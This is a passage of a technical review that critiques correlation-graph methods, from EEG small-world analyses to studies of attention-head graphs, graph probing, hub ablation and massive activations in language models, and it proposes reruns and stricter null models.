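Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022), in *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, suggest creating surrogate data by reshuffling the original signals instead of the finished graph. The surrogate signals go through the same correlation and thresholding steps as the real ones, so the null graphs also contain the triangles that correlation produces automatically. But if the surrogate signals are independent of each other, a difference from this null model shows only that the real signals are related in some way. Hlinka and colleagues point out that a randomly wired system would pass the same test.

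A stricter null model would use signals from a system with random connections. The null model's clustering would depend on the number and strength of those connections. Brain researchers usually turn to correlations because they do not know either. Hlinka and colleagues call constructing a suitable test an open problem, though it should be easier for a language model, whose weights are all available.

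Partial correlation can remove the false edge in the example with regions A, B and C, because the partial correlation between A and C is zero if B accounts for their whole relationship. A full analysis controls for all the other nodes at once, which requires more samples than nodes. Hosseini and Kesler had 90 regions and at most 31 people, so they could not have done this without further assumptions.

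Even with enough samples, the estimates can be very noisy. For $N$ nodes and $L$ samples, Masuda and colleagues give the standard errors, after a standard transformation of the correlations, as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{L-3}} \;\text{ for a correlation}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{L-3-(N-2)}} \;\text{ for a partial correlation.}$$

With 90 regions and 100 samples, these are 0.10 and 0.33. Methods such as the graphical lasso reduce the noise by setting many partial correlations to zero, but the researcher has to choose how strongly to penalise the rest, and this choice affects the number of edges much as a threshold would. In the simulations of four networks, lasso and shrinkage estimates generally came closest to the true small-world index.

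Partial correlation also cannot remove the effect of an unmeasured cause. In the nine-region example, controlling for the other seven regions reduces the correlations from 0.64, 0.32 and 0.16 to 0.31, 0.09 and 0.03. A cut-off of 0.05 would then produce the same false core as before.

Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues avoid both the threshold and the full set of partial correlations by controlling for one node at a time. Their clustering coefficient for node $i$ is

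$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{j<l} \left|\rho_{ij}\,\rho_{il}\,\rho_{jl|i}\right|}{\sum_{j<l} \left|\rho_{ij}\,\rho_{il}\right|} ,$$

an average of the partial correlations between pairs of the node's neighbours, with more weight for neighbours that are strongly correlated with it. If A and C have a correlation of 0.64, they add nothing to B's clustering. But because the formula uses absolute values, a correlation of 0.28 would give them the maximum contribution, even though A and C would then be as weakly correlated as their links to B allow.

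**Weighted graphs.** Keeping all the correlations as edge weights avoids choosing a cut-off, but it does not remove the indirect correlations, and weighted measures can depend on little more than the range of the weights. Ansmann and Lehnertz (2012), in *Surrogate-assisted analysis of weighted functional brain networks*, studied recordings from 21 people with epilepsy and 23 healthy people. They compared each graph with 4,096 copies that had the same weights in random positions. Over the course of a recording, clustering in the real graphs and clustering in the shuffled copies had an average correlation of 0.9996. Their usual clustering formula divides by the largest weight, and the results mostly reflected that weight. Without this division, the correlation was still 0.91.

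Measuring each graph relative to its shuffled copies removed this influence, and some differences between eyes open and eyes closed remained. But for a correlation graph, shuffling the weights has the same flaw as rewiring, because it destroys the triangles that correlation produces automatically.

Repeating the analysis at many densities shows whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice of density. Adamovich and colleagues did this with 146 EEG recordings, removing between 1% and 99% of the connections. With one measure of connection, men had a significantly higher small-world index than women when the graphs kept most of their edges, and a significantly lower one when the graphs kept few. Averaging over all the densities could have hidden both results. Testing many densities would not expose the false small worlds that Hlinka and colleagues found, because they appeared across almost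 the whole range.

### Wiring maps are a different case

Hlinka and colleagues say that they do not challenge small-world findings in structural brain networks. If one nerve fibre runs from A to B and another from B to C, there need not be a third from A to C, so a triangle in a tracer map is a finding about anatomy. The cores that Shanahan and his colleagues found in cats and pigeons do not depend on correlations, and neither does the human core, although the diffusion imaging used to map it has errors of its own. Researchers also use "structural" for graphs like Hosseini and Kesler's, which describe anatomy but have correlations between volumes as edges. Those correlations produce triangles automatically, just as they do in graphs of brain activity.

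## A small-world index for attention heads

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues applied the correlation graph from brain research to language models. The nodes are a model's attention heads, and an edge joins two heads whose activity varies together from one question to the next. They found that models with a higher small-world index did better on reasoning puzzles, and call the index a "signature" of reasoning performance.

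The idea came from studies that linked intelligence in people to small-world brain graphs, but that link now looks doubtful. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, analysed four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. General intelligence was not associated with global efficiency or a measure of small-world structure in any dataset, though it was associated with higher clustering in two. The result for language models could still be right, since it comes from separate data.

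### From queries to edges

A head's query vector, $W_Q x$, determines what the head looks for at other token positions. Huang and colleagues gave each model 400 abstract puzzles from DRE-Bench. Half were Level 1, about the attributes of objects, and half were Level 2, about spatial rules. They recorded each head's query at every token of the model's generated answer, then averaged the queries for each answer. A head with 128-dimensional queries therefore has a table of 400 rows and 128 columns.

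An ordinary correlation compares two columns of numbers, so comparing two tables takes a more general method. For each head, Huang and colleagues first keep the directions that together explain 99% of the variance in its table. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of one head's directions and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the questions. It looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one head has no directions left. The similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ combines all $r$ of these correlations:

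$$S_{ij} = \sum_{q=1}^{r} \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q).$$

The function atanh gives extra weight to high correlations. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.55 to the sum, 0.9 adds 1.47 and 0.99 adds 2.65. Because atanh is infinite at a correlation of exactly 1, the researchers cap the correlations just below 1. They keep the most similar 25% of pairs as edges and compute the index $S_E$, which is the product of clustering and efficiency, each relative to its value under degree-preserving rewiring.

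Canonical correlations have an advantage for transformers because they stay the same when a head's queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix. Much of the arbitrary freedom in a head's weights therefore does not affect them, but it can affect the 99% rule. In a Llama model, for example, doubling part of a head's query and halving the matching part of its key does not change where the head attends, but it can change which directions pass the rule.

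An edge in this graph means that two heads' queries vary together. It does not show that either head uses the other's output, because queries don't capture what a head copies or where it writes.

### The index across models and during training

The table gives the index for six models and the number of heads in each, taken from their published configurations. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct answer, so lower is better. A loss of 0.082 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 92%.

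| Model | Heads | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 2 | Loss, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 1.82 | 0.082 | 1.70 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 1.59 | 0.095 | 1.60 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.098 | 1.59 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 1.22 | 0.114 | 1.27 | 0.340 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 1.19 | 0.138 | 1.21 | 0.341 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.92 | 0.169 | 0.93 | 0.580 |

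On both levels, ranking the models by index gives the same order as ranking them by loss. But larger models tend to perform better, so any quantity that grows with size would give much the same order. Ranking by number of heads, for example, puts only Qwen3-4B out of place.

The number of nodes alone probably doesn't explain the differences. van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, showed that the small-world index depends strongly on network size when the average degree is fixed, but much less when the density is fixed, as it is here. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also have the same layer count, head count and head width, yet their Level 1 indices are 1.22 and 1.59.

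Training gives a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. Huang and colleagues measured seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads.

| Training step | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 2 | Loss, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.509 | 0.46 | 0.826 |
| 11,000 | 0.80 | 0.468 | 0.56 | 0.702 |
| 30,000 | 0.80 | 0.434 | 0.56 | 0.701 |
| 65,000 | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.81 | 0.641 |
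| 71,000 | 0.83 | 0.172 | 0.85 | 0.403 |
| 113,000 | 0.98 | 0.162 | 1.00 | 0.377 |
| 143,000 | 1.01 | 0.137 | 1.19 | 0.375 |

The index rises at every step on both levels while the loss falls. This is the paper's best evidence that the index reflects something training changes. The null model alone cannot explain the trend, because the researchers used the same kind for every checkpoint.

However, the index and the loss changed most at different times. On Level 1, the loss fell by almost half between steps 30,000 and 65,000, while the index rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. On Level 2, the index rose from 1.00 to 1.19 over the last 30,000 steps, while the loss barely changed. Many properties of a model change steadily during training, and any two that do will correlate even if neither affects the other.

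Differences in the generated text could also account for some of the trend. Huang and colleagues computed the loss on the correct answers but built the graphs from the answers the models generated. An early checkpoint may write more repetitive or confused answers than a late one, and its heads would then be processing different text.

Many of the values are also too low for a small world. By Humphries and Gurney's criterion, the index must exceed 1, but it does not for the first six Pythia checkpoints or Llama-3.2-1B on either level. This is surprising, because comparing correlation graphs with rewired ones usually makes them look more like small worlds than they are. Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler for their null model, although Hosseini and Kesler warn against using it for correlation graphs. Perhaps a few heads have very many edges, which would raise the clustering of the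 rewired graphs, or perhaps the graphs fall into separate pieces, which would lower their efficiency. Reporting clustering and efficiency separately would show which.

The paper also gives spreads over three random seeds, which are hard to interpret. For one pruned model, the index is 0.59 with a spread of 0.93. If the spreads were in the same units as the index, they would be larger than most of the differences in the index. But the orderings are so regular that the spreads may be in other units, such as percentages.

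### How similar unrelated heads would look

Canonical correlation analysis searches for the best-matching directions, so it finds high correlations even in unrelated data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the highest correlation to expect by chance. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian data with $p$ and $q$ directions and $N$ samples, it is approximately

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\tfrac{p}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{q}{N}\right)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{q}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{p}{N}\right)},$$

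as long as $p + q$ is less than $N$. With 400 questions and 128 directions per head, this gives 0.93. The formula does not depend much on the data being Gaussian. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved the corresponding limit for any distribution whose extreme values are rare enough.

The same theory gives the whole distribution of chance correlations, and so the similarity score that two unrelated heads would get with 400 questions.

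| Directions kept by the two heads | Highest correlation by chance | Similarity score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | 0.73 | 24 |
| 64 and 128 | 0.85 | 41 |
| 128 and 128 | 0.93 | 81 |

Attention heads have 64 dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B and 128 in the other models. A similar difference can arise within one model, because the 99% rule may keep 120 directions for one head and 40 for another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum depends on the number of directions, but do not report how many the rule kept for each head.

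Heads that keep many directions could become hubs for this reason alone. Suppose 30% of a model's heads are wide, keeping 128 directions, the rest are narrow, keeping 64, and all are unrelated. Pairs of wide heads make up 9% of all pairs and have the highest scores, so they all become edges. The other edges, up to the 25% limit, join a wide head to a narrow one, and no two narrow heads are linked, so the wide heads would look like a connective core.

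This effect would not produce a high small-world index. Any graph with the same degrees as this one must also have a fully linked core and no edges among the narrow heads, so the rewired graphs look much the same and the index is close to 1. If every head kept the same number of directions, unrelated heads would be linked almost at random, and the index would again be close to 1. Chance similarity can explain hubs, a core or a low index, but not Qwen3-14B's index of 1.82.

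Fewer questions would make the scores much less reliable. Huang and colleagues report the index separately for each level, and each level contributed only 200 questions. If each graph used only its own level's questions, subtracting the mean would leave 199 dimensions, so two heads with 128 directions each would have to share at least 57. They would then have at least 57 canonical correlations of exactly 1, even if the heads were unrelated. Each of these correlations would add the maximum the cap allows, so the cap could largely determine the score. Heads that kept fewer than 100 directions would not have this problem.

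### What a high index could mean

Two simple graphs have an index well above 1. The first consists of four equal groups of heads, with every possible edge inside each group and none between groups. Its density is almost exactly 25% and its clustering is 1, about four times that of a random graph. Its efficiency is 0.25, compared with 0.625 for a random graph of the same density, because heads in different groups have no path between them. Its index is $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, about the same as for Qwen3-8B, even though it lacks the short paths between distant nodes that a small world is supposed to have.

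The second graph depends only on the order of the layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers read nearly the same vector, and their heads' queries may vary together simply because their inputs do. In a model with 36 layers of 32 heads, such as Qwen3-8B, linking each head to all the others in its own layer and to every head up to four layers away gives a density of 23%. Clustering is 0.79, compared with about 0.24 in rewired graphs, and efficiency is 0.46, compared with 0.62. The resulting index is about 2.4, higher than any that Huang and colleagues report.

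Real heads do not follow this pattern exactly, or the index would be higher. But even a weak tendency for nearby layers to resemble each other could raise the index from 1 to 1.5. This tendency could also strengthen during training, as distant layers come to do different things. A null model that rewires all edges freely removes the tendency, so its effect on the index looks like small-world structure.

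### Important heads have low bridge scores

Huang and colleagues also looked at where the important heads sit in the graph. They estimated a head's importance by how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in the size of the head's output. They then divided the graph into communities with a standard algorithm and gave each head two scores. If $s_{i,k}$ is the total weight of head $i$'s edges to community $k$, $s_i$ is its total weight, and $c$ is its own community, then

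$$\text{core}_i = \frac{s_{i,c}}{s_i}, \qquad \text{bridge}_i = 1 - \sum_k \left(\frac{s_{i,k}}{s_i}\right)^2 .$$

A head with 90% of its weight in its own community and 10% in one other has a core score of 0.9 and a bridge score of 0.18. A head with its weight split equally among four communities has a core score of 0.25 and a bridge score of 0.75. The core score measures a head's ties to its own community, so a high score does not indicate membership in a connective core. A head in a connective core should have a high bridge score, because it has to link the communities.

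In Llama-3.2-3B, the important heads mostly had low bridge scores. Of the 168 heads in the top quarter for importance, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the other 504 heads. This appears to count against the idea that the model's most important heads form a connective core.

The result for core scores is less clear. Huang and colleagues report that 49.4% of the important heads and 23.8% of the others had core scores above the median. Together, these are 203 of 672 heads, or 30%, although about half should be above the median. This could happen if at least a fifth of the heads had exactly the median score, but it could also be an error.

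The bridge scores also call for caution. The paper adds a tiny constant to $s_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, a head with no edges gets a bridge score of 1 and a core score of 0, the same as a perfect bridge. If unimportant heads tend to be isolated, this alone could produce part of the result.

The bridge score is also sensitive to how researchers build the graph. It is a version of the participation coefficient, which Adamovich and colleagues found to be the measure most affected by thresholding in their EEG graphs. It also depends on how the graph is divided into communities, and *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) notes that the null model used to find communities can affect the quality of the division. If the communities in Llama-3.2-3B are bands of neighbouring layers, heads in the first and last layers would have low bridge scores because they have neighbours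 on only one side, and the finding would be about which layers matter.

Even a reliable bridge score would be weak evidence of communication between heads. A head can distribute information widely without having queries similar to those of the heads that use it. And a head whose queries resemble those of many communities may just be responding to something common to all the questions, such as the length of the answer.

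### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues tested their finding by deleting weights. They used two existing methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, to choose which weights to remove from each part of a model, and their own method, Small-World Allocation (SWA), to set how many. SWA removes fewer weights from layers and heads with high core scores or low bridge scores. They compared it with uniform pruning, with FARMS, which allocates cuts using statistics of the weight matrices, and with ATP, which increases the share of deleted weights by a fixed amount from each layer to the next.

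SWA had the lowest perplexity (prediction error on text) across six models, with 50% or 70% of the weights deleted. It also had the highest average accuracy on seven other tasks. With 70% of the weights deleted by Wanda, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 37.9% with SWA, 35.9% with ATP and 27.6% with uniform pruning. These gains do not depend on any null model, so the scores evidently contain some useful information.

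Most of that information seems to be about layers. Huang and colleagues ran SWA on Qwen3-8B with only its layer scores or only its head scores. The table shows the perplexity after deleting 70% of the weights.

| How the cuts were divided | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| ATP | 28.9 | 57.3 |
| FARMS | 25.1 | 65.5 |
| SWA, head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| SWA, layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
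| SWA, both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

Pruning with head scores alone gave a worse model than uniform pruning, while layer scores alone did about as well as ATP, which uses no graph. The full method was clearly better than either score alone, so head scores do help once the layer scores have set each layer's share. But if the roles of individual heads were the main reason for the gains, head scores would probably also help by themselves.

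ATP is also competitive with SWA on other models. With 70% of the weights deleted by SparseGPT, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 40.4 with ATP and 40.8 to 42.6 with SWA, depending on which of three other benchmarks Huang and colleagues used to build the graph. On Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 106.6 with ATP and 105.3 to 110.9 with SWA.

SWA preserved the index better than the other methods. After SparseGPT deleted half the weights, Qwen3-14B had an index of 0.80 with uniform pruning and 1.14 with SWA. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that preserving small-world organisation improves performance. But SWA uses scores from the same graph, so it could be expected to preserve that graph. Pruning that damages a model less should also leave its activity closer to the original, whether or not small-world structure matters.

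After pruning, a higher index also no longer goes with better performance across models. When SparseGPT uniformly removed half the weights, Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84 versus 0.80) but a lower average accuracy (45.5% versus 57.1%).

### Reruns that would settle the matter

All six models and the Pythia checkpoints are public, so other researchers could rerun the analysis with a few changes.

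| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Give every checkpoint the same written answers | Whether the trend comes from differences in the generated text |
| Keep the same number of directions for every head, and use several thousand questions | Whether hubs come from the similarity score |
| Report clustering and efficiency separately, at every density | Whether the graphs have short paths, and whether the trend depends on the 25% cut-off |
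| Shuffle similarities only among pairs of heads the same number of layers apart | Whether the index reflects more than the order of the layers |
| Leave out heads without edges, and compare important heads with others in the same layer | Whether bridge scores are about individual heads |
| Shuffle the head scores within each layer before pruning | Whether SWA needs the graph's information about heads |

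Huang and colleagues tried a range of densities and chose 25% on the grounds that it gave consistent comparisons between model families. The association may hold at other densities, but choosing the cut-off for consistency could make the association look more consistent than it is.

The fourth change matters most for the small-world claim. This null model would keep any tendency of neighbouring layers to resemble each other but shuffle which heads are similar, and it is easy to build because every head belongs to a known layer. Running the same analysis on an untrained model with random weights would show how much of the index comes from the architecture.

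To test for a connective core, researchers would also have to disable heads. They could disable the non-isolated heads with the highest bridge scores and check whether heads in different communities still affect one another. They would need to compare the result with the effect of disabling equally important heads from the same layers.

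## Correlation graphs of neurons and tests that perturb their hubs

Correlation graphs can also have much smaller nodes than attention heads. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) correlated the individual dimensions of a model's residual stream, a method they call graph probing. They describe the nodes as neurons, but GPT-2 Small has 768 nodes per layer, which matches the width of its residual stream and not the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

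Work on these graphs bears on three separate claims: that a graph predicts how well the model performs, that perturbing the graph's hubs changes the model's behavior, and that the hubs carry communication between other parts of the model. Only the third claim, if true, would make the hubs a connective core.

### Predicting perplexity from a graph

As a model reads a text, each dimension of a layer takes one value per token. If $h_{ik}$ is the value of dimension $i$ at token $k$ and $\bar h_i$ is its mean over the text, the edge between two dimensions is their Pearson correlation,

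$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk}-\bar h_j)^2}} .$$

Each text gives its own graph. Zheng and colleagues collected about 10,000 texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long. They trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the language model's perplexity on a text from all the correlations for that text. For comparison, they also trained probes on the activations themselves. The table gives each probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that it explained, on texts held out from training.

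| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small network | Graph, linear probe | Graph, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Deleting up to 90% of the edges, starting with the weakest, made little difference, and $R^2$ was still above 0.6 with only 1% of the edges left. The method also worked on thresholded graphs of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

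The graph clearly contains information about perplexity, but the comparison with activations is uneven because a GPT-2 Small graph has 294,528 distinct correlations, while an activation vector has 768 numbers. Some of the information may be about the text rather than the model's organisation. Chance correlations between unrelated series have a spread of about 0.06 over 256 tokens and 0.03 over 1,024, so a graph can contain information about the length of its text. Longer texts give the model more context for their later tokens, which tends to lower perplexity. A probe given only the length and repetitiveness of each text would show how much of the result such properties explain.

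He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, did include baselines of this kind in one test. They built the same kind of graph from three models that process images and text together, and trained probes to detect hallucinated answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the graph probe was right 91% of the time. A probe on the average word vector of the question and answer was right 65% of the time, and a probe on their length was right 63% of the time.

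### Disabling and scaling the hubs

Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over all their texts and picked the 50 dimensions with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. The researchers then set 1% of the dimensions in a middle layer (about nine in the smallest model) to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

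Zeroing random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing those with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest of five models and 69.8% in the largest. These percentages are apparently relative to the original accuracy. The models' published MMLU scores range from about 47% to 80%, so all five would end up close to 25%, the score for guessing among four options. The larger drop in larger models therefore reflects their higher starting accuracy and doesn't show that they depend more on their hubs.

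He and colleagues ran a similar test on two of the vision-language models. They defined a node's degree as the sum of its absolute correlations, which is usually called its strength. For each image and question, they zeroed the top 1% of dimensions by degree, the top 1% by activation size, or a random 1%. The tasks used photographs of sports and computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In both models, zeroing the hubs did the most damage. The damage was greatest around layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the layers for which they show results.

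They also multiplied the activity of one named hub in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by different factors. Accuracy fell about equally whether they amplified or suppressed the hubs, which they take as a sign that hubs work within a narrow range of activity. They report no matching test on low-degree dimensions, so it isn't clear whether this sensitivity is specific to hubs.

In a third experiment, on edges, He and colleagues took the most strongly linked pair of dimensions and replaced the activity of one with its partner's activity, with random values, or with its partner's activity with the sign reversed. The first replacement did little harm, the second did more and the third did the most. But the size of the changes could explain this order even if the two dimensions never influenced each other. If both have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, replacing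 one with the other produces a mean squared change of 0.1. Replacing it with an unrelated series of the same scale produces a change of 2, and replacing it with the reversed partner produces a change of 3.9.

Masking small groups of neurons chosen in other ways can do just as much damage. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, to find groups of dimensions in the outputs of MLP layers. Masking ten of these groups, less than 2% of the dimensions, cut GPT-2's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 92% to 54%, while masking a random 15% left it at 91%. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which selects critical neurons without a correlation graph, reports that models work almost normally as more of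 these neurons are masked, then suddenly collapse. So although a large effect is good evidence that a group matters, it is weak evidence that the group matters because of its place in a graph.

### A rotation that removes every edge

The edges of these graphs depend on an arbitrary choice of dimensions, which is the main difficulty with them. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a text has four tokens. The last two columns show the same activity after a rotation by 45 degrees.

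| Token | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ | $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | 1.41 |

The correlation is 0.6 between the original dimensions and exactly 0 between the rotated ones. A neuron that used to read $x_1$ with a weight of 1 now reads the two rotated dimensions with weights of 0.71 and −0.71, so it receives the same four numbers as before.

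The same thing works with any number of dimensions. Every covariance matrix can be written as $\Sigma = Q\Lambda Q^\top$, where $Q$ is a rotation and $\Lambda$ is zero off the diagonal. Rotating the stream by $Q^\top$ gives

$$Q^\top \Sigma\, Q = \Lambda ,$$

so every correlation between two different dimensions disappears. The new dimensions are the principal axes of the activity, which Ashkboos and colleagues use when they prune models. With the matching changes to the weights, and after the conversion that GPT-2's layer normalisation needs, the model computes the same function. But its graph now has no edges at any cut-off, so it has no hubs, clusters or core.

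A single rotation does this exactly only for the activity it was calculated from, whether from one text or many pooled texts. Other texts would still produce some correlations, though not the original ones.

The rotation weakens the claim about prediction much less. A linear probe on the covariances predicts from a weighted sum of them. After a rotation, a probe with suitably rotated weights gives the same prediction, because rotating the covariance matrix preserves its information. (This holds only roughly for Pearson correlations, which discard the variances.) A successful probe is therefore not evidence that the original dimensions, or the hubs among them, are special.

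Zheng and colleagues also propose using the graph as a fingerprint to identify copied models. After 16,000 steps of further training, Pythia-160M's graph still matched the original almost perfectly. However, rotating a copied model's residual stream would change its fingerprint without changing its behaviour.

### Dimensions that training favours

One reply is that training may favor some directions, even though the finished model would work equally well after a rotation. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the choice of dimensions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) finds that the same few dimensions of GPT-2 Medium have outlier activations regardless of the input. If the dimensions were interchangeable, there would be no reason for activity to concentrate in a few of them.

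This reply is sound for the outlying dimensions but weak for the hundreds of others. One could test whether the original dimensions matter by rotating the residual stream at random, building a new graph and zeroing its hubs. If zeroing the new hubs did as much harm as zeroing the old ones, the harm would not depend on anything training had put into the original dimensions.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes outlier activations that exceed 100 and are around 1,000 times larger than the median. They appear in a few fixed dimensions, at the first token and sometimes at a few others, such as full stops. They are common in the models used for graph probing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they reach about 8,000, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports them in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter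 versions.

A single token of this kind can create a hub. Suppose two dimensions are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 over a text of $T$ tokens, except that at the first token they take the values $a$ and $b$. Their correlation is then approximately

$$\rho \approx \frac{ab}{\sqrt{(T+a^2)(T+b^2)}} .$$

Suppose one dimension reaches 1,000 at the first token of a 500-token text while the others reach 10. The large dimension then has a correlation of 0.41 with each of the others, which correlate at only 0.17 with one another. A cut-off of 0.3 leaves a star with the large dimension at its centre. The first token creates this hub in the same way that the shared outside signal created a false core in the nine-region brain example. Because massive activations hardly change between inputs, such a hub would appear in every text, much like the stable hubs that Zheng and colleagues found.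 Leaving out the first token and any other tokens with massive activations would show how many of those hubs remain.

There is one direct hint that the hubs overlap with the dimensions that have massive activations. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) lists dimensions 318 and 1874 as having massive activations in the language model behind Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and dimension 318 is also one of the five hubs that He and colleagues scaled. With 2,048 dimensions, the probability of a match by chance is about 1 in 200. The match is only suggestive, because He and colleagues scaled the hubs at layer 0 and massive activations usually appear a few layers into a model.

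### Harm without a message

Massive activations also show that a component can be essential without carrying information about the text. Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B. The model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became too large to compute. When they replaced the four values with their averages over other texts, accuracy was unchanged. These values must be large, but the model works equally well when they are the same for every text and so give later layers no information about it.

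In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
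| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Zeroing is catastrophic for some models and mild for others, while substituting the average is harmless in all five. The two studies that zeroed hubs in correlation graphs would be more informative if they used averages instead. If accuracy recovered with that change, the hubs would be supplying constant values.

One reason a constant can matter so much is normalisation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that very large dimensions serve mainly to rescale the others. Suppose one dimension in a stream of 2,048 has the value 100 and the rest are 1 or −1. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of them all, which is 2.43. Setting the large dimension to zero reduces this to 1, which makes the others 2.4 times larger. Doubling the large dimension makes them 46% smaller. Both changes disturb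 everything the next layer reads, which could explain why He and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they turned hubs up as well as down.

If replacing a hub with its average lowered accuracy, the hub would carry information that the model uses, but that information might go straight to the output without linking any other parts. The graph can't show whether the hub links other parts, because all its edges join dimensions within one layer, and those dimensions do not send signals to one another. He and colleagues say that the graph is not a wiring diagram. To show that the hub carries signals between components, a researcher would have to change an earlier component, measure the effect on a later one, and check that the effect shrinks when the hub is held at the value it had before the change. Holding other dimensions with similar variance at their earlier values would provide the comparison.

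### Graphs of MLP neurons

MLP neurons make better-defined nodes than residual dimensions. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, so mixing two neurons by a rotation would change what the model computes. Rotating the residual stream leaves the neurons' activity unchanged. Correlations between neurons also stay the same when a neuron's input weights are scaled and its output weights are adjusted to compensate, because this only multiplies the neuron's activity by a positive number. These correlations would still form triangles automatically, as all correlations do.

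Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, built a graph of MLP neurons without using correlations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predicted token. If neuron $j$ has activation $h_j$ and the model gives its top prediction $\hat y$ a probability of $p(\hat y)$, the score is

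$$\left| h_j \,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right| .$$

The study kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt, and linked two neurons if they appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies predict. For example, two neurons that each appear in 0.1% of the prompts would share about 10 prompts by chance, and would need to share about 35 to be linked.

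Later tests are stricter than zeroing hubs. Shilov and colleagues divided the graph into communities and checked on new prompts whether removing a community changed the prediction. They also checked whether keeping the community while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Keeping only these six neurons and four "always on" neurons (those among the most important for more than 20% of prompts), out of 86,016 in those layers, largely preserved the prediction. Communities passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

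This is good evidence that small groups of neurons work together on particular tasks, but the method is designed to find specialised groups rather than a core. Correcting for frequency removes much of a hub's advantage. Shilov and colleagues also removed from the communities all 17 "always on" neurons, which are the natural candidates for a core. These neurons may pass information between communities or supply constants, as massive activations do. Replacing their activity with its average and checking whether communities in early layers still influence those in later layers would help distinguish these possibilities.

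## The same attention heads linked by weights and by activity

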